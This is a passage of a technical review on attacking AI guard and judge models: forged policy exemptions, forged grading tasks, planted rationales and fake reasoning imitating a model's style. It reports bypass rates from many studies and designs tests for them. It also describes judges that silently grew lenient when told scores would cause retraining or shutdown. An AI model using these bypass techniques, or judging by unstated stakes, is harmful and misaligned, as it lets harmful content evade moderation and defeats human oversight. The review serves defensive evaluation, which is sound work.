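The labels may still matter despite this result. They had the same text and role in both runs, so the model may have represented them in nearly the same way. Copying one version over the other would then change nothing, even if the model relied on them. Kanwat did not patch the request or the decoy, which are the positions that differed between the runs, and treats the experiment as uninformative about the rebinding hypothesis.

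A more useful comparison would pair an input that has working labels with the same words unlabelled, since the two produce opposite verdicts. The inputs differ in length, so the researcher would have to align positions carefully. So far, the evidence for rebinding is behavioural.

### Forged clauses that change the rule

A spoofed policy clause imitates the developer's rules without supplying a new text to judge. It might state that the platform has suspended its rules, or that they exempt a certain kind of post. If g(π, c) is the verdict a guard gives to content c under policy π, the two attacks try to replace different inputs:

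- A spoofed clause aims for g(π′, h), the harmful text h under a weaker policy π′.
- Target rebinding aims for g(π, d), a decoy d under the real policy.

Tests that detect rebinding by varying the decoy's harm can miss a guard that accepts forged rules, because a forged rule has no decoy.

Kanwat's Shieldstral experiments come close to testing a rule change. In five exploratory variants on 45 requests, the forged question was about something unrelated to safety, and the forged document repeated the harmful request. The correct answer to the forged question was "no", but only 0 to 9% of the requests got through. Kanwat concludes that changing the question alone does not affect the verdict.

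Another possible reason for that result is that Shieldstral doesn't treat unrelated questions as grading tasks. An unrelated question also cleared only 9% when a harmless decoy followed it. A better test would repeat the harmful request under a forged question about a different hazard. Shieldstral would probably treat that question as a grading task, and "no" would still be the correct answer. The forged instructions in the main experiment don't settle the matter either, because they contained an order and no exemption.

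*GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) includes the most direct test of a forged policy clause. It is a benchmark that checks whether models follow moderation rules that change with the setting. It has 2,000 texts for this task and four rule sets, for places such as esports chat and shopping reviews. Each rule set lists forbidden behaviour and permits everything else. In one experiment, the researchers put a false notice before the content, saying that the rules were suspended and the content was exempt. They tested this on DeepSeek-v3.1, a general language model, with its reasoning mode off.

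The mean F1 score fell from 0.60 to 0.58. Dong and colleagues call this degradation negligible and conclude that the model's main problem is applying changing rules, with or without an attacker. But F1 is a poor measure of a bypass, because it rewards a model for raising fewer false alarms as well as for catching violations. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, rose slightly from 0.44 to 0.45. Recall, the share of violations caught, follows from the other two:

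R = F₁ · P / (2P − F₁).

The averages imply a recall of about 0.94 without the notice and 0.82 with it, so the notice would have made the model miss roughly one in eight of the violations it had been catching. This is only an estimate, since it treats rounded averages over four rule sets as the result of a single test and assumes that F1 measures the detection of violations. Still, a two-point drop in F1 can accompany a much larger loss of detections.

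It is also unclear how much of that loss came from the fake rule, because the notice included an order to classify the content as safe. A bare claim that the text broke no policy gave an F1 of 0.60 and a precision of 0.46, which implies a recall of about 0.86 by the same formula. The figures are too rounded to distinguish the two attacks, so the experiment doesn't show that imitating policy adds anything to a bare claim.

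A different injection had a much clearer effect on the benchmark's other task, which uses 12 fixed categories. Coverage, which measures how completely the model identified the violations in a text, fell from 0.86 to 0.64. This injection also tried to suspend the rules, but it added a persona (a special mode) and an order to drop the model's safety guidelines.

### Evidence from automatic grading

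Researchers have tested closely related attacks on automatic marking of school and university work, where the "policy" is a marking rubric and the content is a student's answer. In *Important You should give me full credits!*, Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026) wrote five attack templates. One tries to overwrite the rubric and another substitutes a different question, which correspond almost exactly to changing the rule and changing the task. The study used 30 questions, with 100 real student answers to each, and five general language models prompted as graders.

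Their hand-written attacks raised the score of every answer marked by Llama 3.1 8B and fewer than 10% of those marked by Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the results combine the templates, so they don't show which one was responsible. Unlike in most of Kanwat's tests, the student's answer sits in the middle of the prompt. Genuine instructions can follow it, so a forged task would not necessarily be the last task in the prompt.

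The same study tested long lists of real student answers, each labelled with full marks whatever its quality and paired with a made-up favourable explanation. The lists changed even the scores given by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had resisted the hand-written attacks. This matters for policies that include labelled examples, as OpenAI recommends for gpt-oss-safeguard. An attacker might change how the model applies the rule by imitating those examples, without writing any policy clause, although a long list would be conspicuous in a short post.

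*Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) reports a simpler test. Text posing as an override of the grading instructions raised essay scores by an average of 6.43 points on a 27-point scale, with increases of 2 to 16 points. The grading prompt had no protection against injection, and the override directly demanded the highest score, so the test measures obedience as much as acceptance of a new rule. An essay score can also rise by a few points without crossing any boundary, whereas an attack on a guard succeeds only if it changes the verdict.

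### A fair test of a spoofed clause

A guard can resist a forged exemption because it recognises where the clause came from or because it gives little weight to exemptions in general. GMP gives some reason to worry about the second. GPT-4.1 had a precision of 0.72 on the rules for shopping reviews but 0.51 on those for esports chat, which permit many insults. Dong and colleagues suggest that models rely on how offensive the words sound instead of applying the permission. Such a model may well ignore an attacker's fake exemption too, but this is a weak defence because it also ignores the developer's real ones.

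Some developers are training guards to follow exemptions more closely. *SingGuard* (2026) warns that a model won't necessarily adapt to a new policy placed in its prompt. Its training examples therefore include the same content under different rules, and adding an exemption can change the correct label from unsafe to safe. This should make the guard more useful to developers, but it also makes forged exemptions important to test, since the guard has learned that an exemption can reverse a verdict.

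*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes an experiment by Ding and colleagues in which natural-looking edits to a judge's rubric reduced accuracy in a targeted area by up to 27.9%, while performance on the overall benchmark held steady. Those attackers could edit the real rubric, which someone who only writes a post cannot do. But the result suggests how much damage forged policy text could do if a guard treated it as genuine, and how easily an average score could hide that damage.

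A tester should first put the proposed clause in the real policy and check that it changes the verdict. Otherwise the test may be uninformative, as when Li and colleagues moved an injected sentence from Jev's content into the developer's instructions. It got nothing past Jev there and at most 7% past the language-model judges. The sentence had done almost nothing in the content either, so the comparison couldn't show whether its location mattered.

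For a spoofed exemption, the tester can run the same flagged items under three conditions and measure the share that the guard clears in each:

| Condition | What a high clearance rate means |
|---|---|
| The exemption is in the developer's policy | The guard applies real exemptions |
| The same exemption is in the content | The guard may be accepting a forged rule |
| An exemption for an unrelated hazard is in the content | The guard is reacting to official-looking text, whatever it says |

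A guard that separates policy from content should have a high rate in the first condition and rates near its normal run-to-run variation in the other two. If the matching exemption works when placed in the content and the unrelated one does not, the guard is probably applying the forged rule. The clauses should not include an order to return a safe verdict or a second text to grade, because either could cause a bypass for a different reason.

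## Testing planted rationales and forged reasoning

An attacker can try to sway a reasoning guard by putting a planted rationale, an argument that the content is allowed, in the content itself. For example, a marketplace seller might end a scam post with a paragraph that goes through the policy rule by rule and concludes that no rule applies. In gpt-oss-safeguard's format, the post comes last in the input, so the guard would read the seller's conclusion just before it starts to write its own.

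Whether a planted rationale works depends partly on whether the guard mistakes it for its own earlier reasoning, and partly on whether written reasoning affects the guard's verdict at all. Nobody appears to have published a test of a reasoning guard against a rationale that copies the guard's style and ends in a verdict. The available evidence comes from chat models, models that judge other systems' work, and guards that were not under attack.

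### How a model recognises its own reasoning

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell argue that language models infer who wrote a text more from its style than from the role markers around it. This leads to an error they call role confusion, in which text that imitates a role gains the authority developers meant for that role. Reasoning carries a lot of authority because a reasoning model is supposed to act on the conclusions it has just reached.

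To test this, they needed to measure which role a model assigns to each token. Ordinary conversations are poor training material for such a measure, because a user's text has both user markers and a user's style, and a classifier could learn either. Their role probes avoid the problem by holding the text constant:

1. Sample ordinary web text that contains no instructions (1,250 sequences for each model).
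2. Make five copies of each sequence and wrap them in the markers for system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool text.
3. Run every copy through the model and record the hidden state h_t, the vector that the model computes for token t at a given layer.
4. Train a linear classifier to predict the role from h_t. The words are the same in all five copies, so the classifier can learn only what the markers change.
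5. Apply the trained probe to new text.

A linear probe of this kind usually gives each role k the probability

P(k | h_t) = exp(w_k · h_t + b_k) / Σ_j exp(w_j · h_t + b_j),

where w_k and b_k are the weights it has learned for that role. Ye and colleagues call the probability for the reasoning role "CoTness", after chain of thought.

They first tried the probes on a two-turn conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI later tuned into the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard. With the correct markers, the model's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness, while the user's text averaged 3% and the assistant's answers 5%. With all markers removed, the reasoning still averaged 83%. They then put the whole conversation inside user markers, as if a user had typed it. The reasoning-style text again averaged 85%, and the probes gave it a 2% probability of being user text.

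The earlier result came from one short conversation, but a larger test on four models gave a similar result. The researchers took 200 real conversations and moved user-style text into tool markers. The probability that this text was user text stayed between 76% and 88%, and the probability that it was tool text never exceeded 20%.

The probes may be detecting a reasoning-like style rather than a mistake about authorship. Reasoning markers normally precede text that sounds like reasoning, so a model could use one internal feature for both the markers and the style. High CoTness would then show that the model detected the style, but not that it treated the text as its own. The main reply to this objection is that CoTness also predicts whether an attack works.

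The probability that the probes assigned to a token belonging to the system role fell steadily with the token's distance from the start of the input, and inserting system markers further along made no difference. If guards behave the same way, they may recognize the last clauses of a long policy less strongly as the developer's text than the first ones.

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) tested role probes trained on a Qwen and a Gemma model as attack detectors. The probes measured how strongly untrusted text registered as system text, both in attacks and in harmless text built from matching templates. The AUROC, which is the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless text, ranged from 0.63 to 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing. A probe with an AUROC in this range would be a poor detector if used alone, though the test was exploratory and did not measure CoTness.

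### Forged reasoning against chat models

Ye and colleagues then used role confusion as the basis for an attack. For each of 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set, a second language model wrote fake reasoning that imitated the target's style and justified helping. The researchers sent each request and its fake reasoning in a single user message and made only one attempt.

The tests covered six OpenAI models. Plain requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded at most 4% of the time. Forged reasoning succeeded more than 80% of the time on o4-mini and both gpt-oss models, and 17% to 52% of the time on the three GPT-5 models. In a separate test, an agent had to summarise a web page containing a hidden command to upload a secret file. The command alone worked 0 to 2% of the time on most models and 26% of the time on gpt-oss-20b. Forged reasoning raised the rate to between 56%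 and 70%.

Two ablations, each changing one part of the attack, help explain why. In the first, some forgeries justified the request with a plausible reason and others with an absurd one, such as the colour of the user's shirt. The plausible forgeries succeeded 63% of the time and the absurd ones 60%. A model that was evaluating the argument should have rejected the absurd ones far more often.

In the second ablation, another language model rephrased each forgery, keeping the argument but removing the vocabulary and sentence patterns typical of the target's reasoning. Success fell from 61% to 10%, and average CoTness fell from 79% to 29%. The models' genuine reasoning averaged 68% CoTness, lower than the original forgeries.

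Across all 626 attempts, the attack succeeded 9% of the time in the group with the lowest CoTness and 90% in the group with the highest. Part of this difference repeats the second ablation's finding, because the 626 attempts mix the original forgeries with the rephrased ones. A stronger test would measure whether CoTness still predicts success among forgeries in the same style. The researchers ran a similar test on agent attacks. Even among templates that all claimed to come from the user, text that registered more strongly as a user's succeeded more often.

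These experiments tested chat models and agents, not guards. They matter for gpt-oss-safeguard because its parent models were among the most vulnerable to forged reasoning. OpenAI's further tuning could have reduced or worsened this weakness. A guard may also be more likely than a chat model to treat a rationale as part of the material under review, because its job is to classify the text, not answer it.

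The guard's role boundary may offer little protection, since Kanwat's forged tasks got past it, though they contained no fake reasoning.

### Judges that read another system's reasoning

A second line of research looks at judges that receive reasoning openly labelled as somebody else's. *Gaming the Judge* (2026), a January study from the University of Michigan, LG AI Research and the University of Illinois, covers models that decide whether a web agent completed its task. A recorded run has K steps,

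T = ((o_i, c_i, a_i)), for i = 1 to K,

where o_i is what the agent saw, c_i is its reasoning and a_i is its action. The researchers rewrote every c_i and left the observations and actions alone. Any systematic change in the verdict therefore comes from the reasoning.

The study used 800 runs and nine judges that could read both text and screenshots. The main measure was the false-positive rate, the share of failed runs that a judge marked as successful. When the rewritten reasoning claimed progress that had not happened, this rate rose by 20 to 30 percentage points on GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V. Making the reasoning sound more confident without adding claims raised it by 5 to 10 points. Making it sound slow and careful had comparatively little effect.

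Fabricated progress affected some judges less than others. It added about 7.5 points on o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, and a prompt that warned them not to trust the agent's reasoning cut this to about 3. The same warning reduced the increase from 27 to 18 points on GPT-4o and only from 36 to 32 on Pixtral-12B. Greater resistance often meant that the judges missed more runs that had succeeded.

In these experiments, false content did more damage than style, the reverse of the chat-model result. The two findings are compatible because these judges, unlike the chat models, were supposed to use the agent's reasoning as evidence, and that reasoning misstated what had happened on the screen. A judge could accept the false statements while correctly identifying their author.

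A guard that reviews agent transcripts is in much the same position, since the agent's reasoning is a legitimate part of its input. A guard that checks marketplace posts has an advantage because the scam is in the text itself and a rationale can't hide it. The increases of 20 to 30 points therefore justify testing planted rationales on guards, but they are a poor estimate of the bypass rate.

Susceptibility also varies with the strength of the judge. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) asked ten models to mark answers to factual questions, with and without the reasoning that had produced them. On one set of questions, only 23.2% of the answers were correct. Qwen3-8B accepted 57.8% of the answers when given them alone and 88.0% when also given the reasoning. Adding the reasoning instead lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's acceptance rate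 from 43.0% to 18.8% and made its marking more accurate.

Every judge, including the strong ones, became more likely to accept wrong answers when DeepSeek-V3.1 had written the answers and reasoning. Tu and colleagues also inserted true but irrelevant facts into the reasoning, which made it less fluent, and nearly all the judges rejected more answers. When false statements replaced those facts, the judges rejected still more. This suggests that judges respond to both how fluent the reasoning is and what it claims. The results also suggest that a small guard might be easier to mislead than a large one, although judging trivia answers is very different from applying a content policy.

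### Does the written reasoning decide the verdict?

A planted rationale might matter less if a guard's verdict is already fixed before it starts writing. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) presents some evidence that this happens. The paper introduces ResponseGuard, which classifies text and images in one pass without reasoning, and compares it with GuardReasoner-VL-3B, which writes out its reasoning.

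Na had GuardReasoner-VL-3B write its reasoning five times for the same input and compared the verdicts pairwise. If ŷ(c) is the verdict after reasoning c, the measure is

φ = Pr[ŷ(c) ≠ ŷ(c′)],

where c and c′ are two independent chains of reasoning about the same input. The verdicts differed in 2.5% of pairs for text and 7.8% for images. The length of the reasoning had almost no correlation with whether the verdict was correct (−0.03). Na concludes that the reasoning may largely justify a decision the guard has already made. Na's earlier work on LeanGuard also found that fresh reasoning almost never changed a text guard's verdict.

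A guard that decided in advance would show low disagreement, but so would one whose reasoning fully determined its verdict and nearly always reached the same conclusion. Suppose a guard's verdict always follows its reasoning, and a share q of its chains on each item favours the same verdict. The pairwise disagreement rate given earlier, 2q(1 − q), equals 0.025 when q ≈ 0.987. A guard that relied completely on its reasoning would therefore produce Na's result if about 99 in 100 chains on each item favoured the same verdict.

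Another of Na's measurements is just as ambiguous. When GuardReasoner-VL-3B reached its verdict, 99.8% of its scores were almost exactly zero or one. The verdict could have been settled early, or the reasoning could have just reached a conclusion that left only one sensible word to write next.

To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would have to replace the guard's reasoning with a chain that reaches the opposite conclusion and see whether the verdict changes to match. Resampling can't tell them apart, because all the chains come from the same guard and the same input. Na acknowledges testing only one reasoning guard and one family of benchmarks, and the resampling test involved no attack.

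A guard that decides before it starts reasoning would still be vulnerable, because it reads the planted rationale in the content before it decides. Most of the damage would then happen before the guard writes its first word.

### What each explanation predicts

There are two rival explanations for why a planted rationale might work. Under role confusion, the guard treats the text as its own reasoning and acts on the conclusion. Under persuasion, the guard treats the text as external but still gives weight to its argument or factual claims. The early-verdict idea instead concerns whether the guard's own reasoning can still change the outcome.

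| Change in the test | Role confusion | Persuasion | Early verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the rationale in a plain style | Bypass rate falls sharply | Little change | No clear prediction |
| Replace a plausible argument with an absurd one | Little change | Bypass rate falls | No clear prediction |
| Use a guard that never learned to reason in writing | Bypass rate should be low | Rationale can still work | Rationale can still work |
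| Replace the guard's genuine reasoning with a contrary chain | Verdict should follow the new chain | No clear prediction | Verdict stays the same |

These accounts can overlap. A guard might give weight to a false claim partly because the claim sounds like its own reasoning, and it might do so before writing anything. Guards may also differ, as they did with forged grading tasks.

A developer needs to know the cause of the bypasses to choose a remedy, but could learn little about it from a high bypass rate alone. A policy instruction to ignore arguments in the content might reduce persuasion. It would probably help less against role confusion, because the guard would not treat the argument as part of the content.

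Ye and colleagues point out another problem with teaching models to distrust text that resembles reasoning. A model that cannot tell its own reasoning from an imitation would have to distrust both, which would make its reasoning less useful. A guard model could then give worse verdicts on difficult but harmless posts.

### The closest test on a reasoning guard

In their study of safety judges, Zhou and colleagues placed a block of fake reasoning before 300 harmful chatbot replies. They based it on an earlier finding that reflective-sounding text can sway reasoning models that act as judges. They also tested other additions, including a short preface claiming to have weighed the ethics of answering. For the fake reasoning and the preface, the table shows the share of replies that each judge had correctly flagged but cleared once the text was added.

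| Judge | Fake reasoning | Ethical preface |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 1.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, general prompt | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.0% | 2.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The result for gpt-oss-safeguard is encouraging. The language-model judges flagged at least 93% of the harmful replies without any addition, so the zero result is based on roughly 280 to 300 items and rules out a true rate much above 1.4% for this text. The rates of 1.8% and 2.4% for the fake reasoning are low enough that chance could explain the imbalance between verdicts that became more lenient and those that became stricter. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the fake reasoning only made the judge stricter, as the disclaimer had.

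However, the fake reasoning was a weak version of a planted rationale. It mentioned harm, legality and safety guidelines, then stated that a decision had been made, but it gave no verdict on the content. It also imitated a chatbot deciding how to answer a request, whereas gpt-oss-safeguard's own reasoning compares content with a policy. If forged reasoning works through role confusion, a forgery in the wrong style should fail. The same text preceded every reply, so it could not address the details of any particular one. It also came before the harmful material rather than next to the point where the guard starts to reason.

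In the policy they gave the guard, Zhou and colleagues also instructed it to judge the content and ignore the tone. Under this policy, the guard ignored generic fake reasoning. The experiment doesn't show how it would respond to a tailored rationale that ended in the verdict the attacker wanted.

### Verdicts that change without a trace in the reasoning

*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, April 2026) gives some reason to doubt that a developer can catch planted rationales by reading the guard's reasoning. The researchers added one sentence to each judge's system prompt about the consequences of its scores. In one version, low scores would lead to the evaluated model's retraining. In another, low scores would lead to its permanent shutdown, and in a third, high scores would lead to its release to millions of users. The judges classified the same 1,520 responses as safe or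 unsafe under each version and under a neutral prompt.

DeepSeek-R1-32B, the only one of the three judges that reasoned in writing, changed the most. It called 33.1% of one group of subtly harmful responses unsafe under the neutral prompt, but 23.3% when the prompt said that high scores would lead to release. For the two other judges, which ran at temperature zero, the share of these responses flagged fell by 4.0 to 7.3 percentage points under the three added sentences.

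Gupta and colleagues searched all 4,560 of DeepSeek-R1-32B's reasoning traces from the three altered versions for mentions of retraining, shutdown, deployment, stakes in general or strategic hedging. They found none. They conclude that the sentence influenced verdicts in a way that ordinary inspection of the reasoning can't detect.

The zero is striking, but the search relied on keyword categories and could have missed indirect references. Most of the 4,560 verdicts probably didn't change, so there was no influence for their reasoning to mention. DeepSeek-R1-32B also ran at a temperature of 0.6, so random variation could account for some of its changed verdicts. The drop of 9.8 points was the largest of 72 comparisons, so it is probably somewhat inflated.

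The overall claim of leniency is also somewhat weaker than the paper presents it. The significance test counts 58 of the 72 comparisons as lenient, but these include comparisons where the judge did not change. Some groups, such as polite refusals, had almost no unsafe verdicts to begin with, so a lack of change there is little evidence of leniency. The test also treats the 72 comparisons as independent, although they reuse the same responses and neutral verdicts. The consistent drops in unsafe verdicts on subtly harmful responses across three judges are better evidence.

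The sentence in this study was in the system prompt, where an attacker who controls only the content could not have put it. Text in the content might still change a verdict without appearing in the guard's reasoning, so reasoning that doesn't mention a planted rationale is weak evidence that the rationale had no effect. Human reviewers may have more difficulty when the guard repeats the attacker's argument as its own, because the log will then contain a tidy explanation for the wrong verdict.

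### An experiment that would settle it

The missing experiment needs an open-weight guard that writes out its reasoning, and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b is an obvious choice. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for guards that receive their policy at run time, describes a suitable setup, with the policy in the developer message and the conversation in the user message. It also includes DynaGuard-8B, whose prompt makes written reasoning optional. A tester could therefore run the same weights with and without reasoning, which is a cleaner comparison than testing two different guards.

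The tester would start with items that the guard flags reliably on repeated clean runs. Each item would then get one of five additions of similar length, all in the same position at the end of the content:

- Neutral filler.
- A bare statement that the content complies with the policy, padded with filler.
- A plausible rationale in the guard's own reasoning style.
- The same rationale in a plain style.
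- An absurd rationale in the guard's own style.

As in the test of spoofed clauses, none of these should contain an order, a second text to grade, or a claim that somebody else has already approved the content. The plausible rationale should argue only from the policy and the visible text, so that the correct verdict stays the same.

Comparing the third and fourth additions tests the effect of style, and comparing the third and fifth tests the effect of the argument. A few dozen items would be enough to detect an effect as large as the one on chat models, where removing the style cut success from 61% to 10%. Smaller effects need more items. For example, distinguishing a bypass rate of 10% from one of 5% with 80% power takes about 430 flagged items per group if the groups use different items. Using the same items in every group would usually reduce that number.

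The next step is to put the plausible rationale where the guard's own reasoning normally goes, then let the guard continue to its verdict. Only a tester who runs the model can do this, not an outside attacker. If the rationale changes the verdict when placed in the reasoning channel but has little effect in the content, the guard is distinguishing its own reasoning from an imitation. If it works equally well in both places and its effect depends on style, the cause is probably role confusion. If it fails in the reasoning channel, the verdict probably doesn't depend much on the written reasoning. In that case, a rationale that still works in the content would be influencing the guard before the guard starts writing.

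Role probes trained on the guard itself would provide a further check. The tester should compare CoTness with bypass rate within each of the five groups, to avoid mistaking a difference between groups for evidence about individual items. The tester should also read the reasoning for every verdict that changed and record whether it repeats, rejects or never mentions the rationale, because a keyword search could miss a paraphrase.

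A low bypass rate in this experiment would apply only to fixed rationales. The tester should therefore finish by having a language model rewrite the rationale up to a stated number of times, with the same limit for neutral filler.

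## Choosing between an encoder classifier and a generative guard

Forged approvals, grading tasks and rationales all target a guard that reads its task and the untrusted text together. A developer could try to avoid these attacks by using an encoder classifier, which reads no task. The reasoning is that a model able to follow a written policy can also follow an attacker's text, whereas an encoder classifier has no instructions to override.

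This is a fair account of how the two designs work, but there is little evidence that it predicts bypass rates. Some encoders miss so much harmful content even without an attack that resistance to injected text would help little.

### What an encoder takes away from the attacker

An encoder classifier computes its verdict as f_θ(c), where c is the content and θ is the set of weights fixed in training. The policy exists only in θ, so an attacker can't replace it by adding text to c. A policy-as-prompt guard computes f_θ(π, c), where π is the written policy, so it may follow a forged clause or task in c instead of π.

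The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines safety classification as an instruction-following task, in which the model receives a task definition, policies, categories, a dialogue and a required output format. Alibaba built the guard on versions of Qwen3 that it had already trained to follow instructions.

An attacker can still influence an encoder's verdict by adding words that the encoder learned to associate with harmless text, and a fake moderator's approval might contain such words. But the attacker can't replace the question, amend the policy or exploit the answer format, because an encoder has none of these.

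The argument also conflates two features of a guard, reading a policy at run time and generating text. Jev reads a policy at run time but doesn't generate text, and a search still found injected orders that reversed most of its correct decisions, so removing text generation is not enough to prevent these attacks.

### Does better instruction following make injection easier?

*Silent Egress* (2026) argues that a model that followed instructions perfectly would carry out injected ones exactly as written, so larger models are probably at greater risk. However, its experiments used only one model, with 7 billion parameters.

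*Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026) measured how model size affects the rate at which language models follow injected instructions. The models produced training data by answering questions about a document in which the researchers had planted an instruction that conflicted with the requested task. The Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters followed the planted instruction 26% of the time, the 4-billion model 74% and the 32-billion model 95%.

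The smallest model mostly stayed on task because it couldn't carry out the competing instruction. A small guard wouldn't have that protection, because an instruction injected to manipulate a guard usually calls for a one-word verdict, which any guard can produce.

A more direct test of the claim is to attack models that were never trained to follow instructions in general. *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) did this with JATMO, a method that fine-tunes such a model for one task. Attacks succeeded much less often than on instruction-tuned models, but some still worked. The paper suggests that the models learned a tendency to follow commands from the tutorials and forum posts in their pretraining text. Models that produced better output were also more susceptible to the attacks.

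Results from AI agents are more mixed. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of injections that reach agents through outside material, attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time on GPT-5, 12.6% on the newer GPT-5.4 and 8.4% on the small GPT-5-Nano. The gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5-Nano fits the claim, but GPT-5.4's lower rate shows that a newer model need not be easier to attack. *Safety in Large Reasoning Models*, an April 2025 survey, also cites a finding that attacks on reasoning models succeeded less often when the models could use more computation for each answer.

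None of those models was a guard. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard scored below its base models on most of the company's tests of conflicting instructions, which is consistent with the claim, but OpenAI doesn't know the cause. Kanwat's benchmark of five generative guards is better evidence, and most of its results count against the claim. Orders alone did little on four of the guards, while forged task structure worked on all five, so obedience is a poor explanation for most of the bypasses.

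Reading the developer's policy at run time did not make a guard more vulnerable either. Kanwat counted how many of the 52 attack families cleared more than half of each guard's flagged items:

| Guard | Policy, as Kanwat classifies it | Families above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Fixed categories | 44 |
| Shieldstral 3B | Developer's, at run time | 36 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | Fixed categories | 25 |
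| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | Developer's, at run time | 16 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Fixed categories | 8 |

Among the guards with fixed categories, one ranks highest and another ranks lowest. This grouping is debatable, since *ADAGUARD* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) counts Qwen3Guard among the guards that take their policy at run time. Moving it there would make the claim look worse. The benchmark can't settle the matter because it has only five guards, which differ in size and in the items they flag. It also has no encoder to compare them with, since all five generate text.

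### One sentence with opposite effects

Li and colleagues found the sharpest contrast between the two designs. When they added a sentence to phishing emails that called the email a training example, Llama Guard 3 8B, a generative guard, missed 62% of the ones it had previously flagged. When they added a matching sentence to tool outputs that contained injected instructions, the detection rate of Prompt Guard 2, Meta's encoder for detecting injections and jailbreaks, rose from 66% to 100%.

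Llama Guard 3 flagged 52 of 100 phishing emails without the sentence and about 20 with it. This drop is not noise, since the model's verdicts on clean emails never varied.

The two models were doing different tasks, so this result does not show that encoders are better. A sentence that comments on the input is irrelevant to whether an email is phishing, but it resembles the attacks an injection detector is trained to find. Li and colleagues also attribute the difference to what each model had learned to recognise. WebAgentGuard, which generates text, sometimes reacted to injected orders in the same way, so this behaviour is not limited to encoders.

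Other models' results on the phishing emails also count against a simple link between following instructions well and being vulnerable to injection. The same injected sentence led five general language models to clear 0 to 28% of the emails they had flagged, and Jev to clear none. The general models presumably follow instructions much better than Llama Guard 3 does, yet the sentence affected them less.

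Prompt Guard 2's threshold makes its result harder to interpret. At the other systems' threshold of 0.5, it would have flagged none of the injections, and half of its scores were at or below 0.002. Li and colleagues instead set its threshold at the 99th percentile of its scores on clean tool outputs, which is so low that a small rise in the score could be enough to flag an item. Adding the sentence to harmless tool outputs as well would show whether the encoder detects attacks better or just flags everything that contains the sentence.

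Neither task suits both models, though testing them on the same one would be a fairer comparison. Prompt Guard 2 has no label for phishing. Llama Guard 3 can be run on the injection task, but with no attack applied it detected only 30% of injections, which would leave about 30 flagged items to test.

### How encoders fail without obeying anything

Even with the adjusted threshold, the 86-million-parameter version of Prompt Guard 2 detected only 64% of ordinary injections, with a false-positive rate of 5%. The 22-million-parameter version detected 11%, with a false-positive rate of 4%. The general language models detected 95 to 98% with no false positives.

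The share of harmful items that pass is m + (1 − m) × b, where m is the miss rate without an attack and b is the share of otherwise caught items that an attack gets through (the bypass rate). The larger Prompt Guard 2 would pass 36% of injections even if an attack changed none of its verdicts. A judge that misses 5% without an attack would pass as many only at a bypass rate of about 33%, since 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.33 ≈ 0.36. It would need a bypass rate of about 88% to pass as many as the smaller Prompt Guard 2.

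An encoder also detects only the categories it was trained to label. Prompt Guard 2 was built to detect injections and jailbreaks, and at the same thresholds its two versions flagged 16% and 8% of the harmful requests in JailbreakBench. A developer can't extend it to other harms by editing a written policy.

Retraining can produce an encoder that works only on familiar examples. *PromptSleuth* (2025) fine-tuned Prompt Guard 2 until it classified an existing dataset perfectly. The researchers then changed the content of the attacks while keeping their task structure, and the fine-tuned model missed 85 of 100.

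Attackers can also disguise the text. In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) found that altering characters could get attacks past detectors of this kind.

### What LeanGuard compared

LeanGuard (Na, June 2026) is the best evidence that a small encoder can match a reasoning guard on accuracy. Na used the public training data of GuardReasoner, a generative guard that reasons before it answers. Each of the 127,465 examples has both a verdict and a written chain of reasoning, so Na could train the same base model with or without the reasoning and change nothing else.

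The scores below are averages of three F1 scores, for harmful requests, harmful responses and refusals. Na trained each version three times.

| Base model | Parameters | Trained with reasoning | Trained on labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (generative) | 1.24 billion | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5 (generative) | 220 million | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| ModernBERT (encoder, LeanGuard) | 395 million | Not applicable | 82.90 |

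The Llama row isolates the effect of reasoning, and the difference of 0.07 is well within the variation between training runs. Reasoning hurt T5 a lot, but Na treats that result only as supporting evidence, because models like T5 may have a separate problem with generating long text before the verdict.

The encoder's lead of about 1.5 points over the Llama model is weaker evidence about design, because ModernBERT is newer and was pretrained differently. Na also updated all of ModernBERT's weights, but adapted the heavier generative models by training a small set of added weights. Na therefore claims only that an encoder is sufficient for these tests, not that encoders are inherently better. Na also suggests that the tests may be too easy for reasoning to help.

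The encoder clearly did better when false alarms had to be rare. With the false-positive rate held at 1%, it caught 44.8% of harmful items, while the reasoning guard caught 10.1%. The reasoning guard's scores clustered near zero and one, so a developer had few intermediate values for setting a strict threshold.

Na's estimate that the encoder needs about 100 times less computation is less secure. It rests on

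cost ratio ≳ (T + 1) · |θ| / |φ|,

where T is the number of tokens that the reasoning guard generates and |θ| and |φ| are the parameter counts of the two models. The formula charges the guard for a full pass over the input for every new token. Serving software normally stores its earlier computation, so the guard processes the input once and then one token at a time. For an input of 512 tokens and 100 tokens of reasoning, that brings the ratio down to roughly (612/512) × (1.24/0.395) ≈ 4. The delay remains a real cost, because the guard has to generate its tokens one after another.

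None of these results measures resistance to injection, because Na never added injected text to the test items. Two guards with the same F1 score could have injection bypass rates of 0% and 100%.

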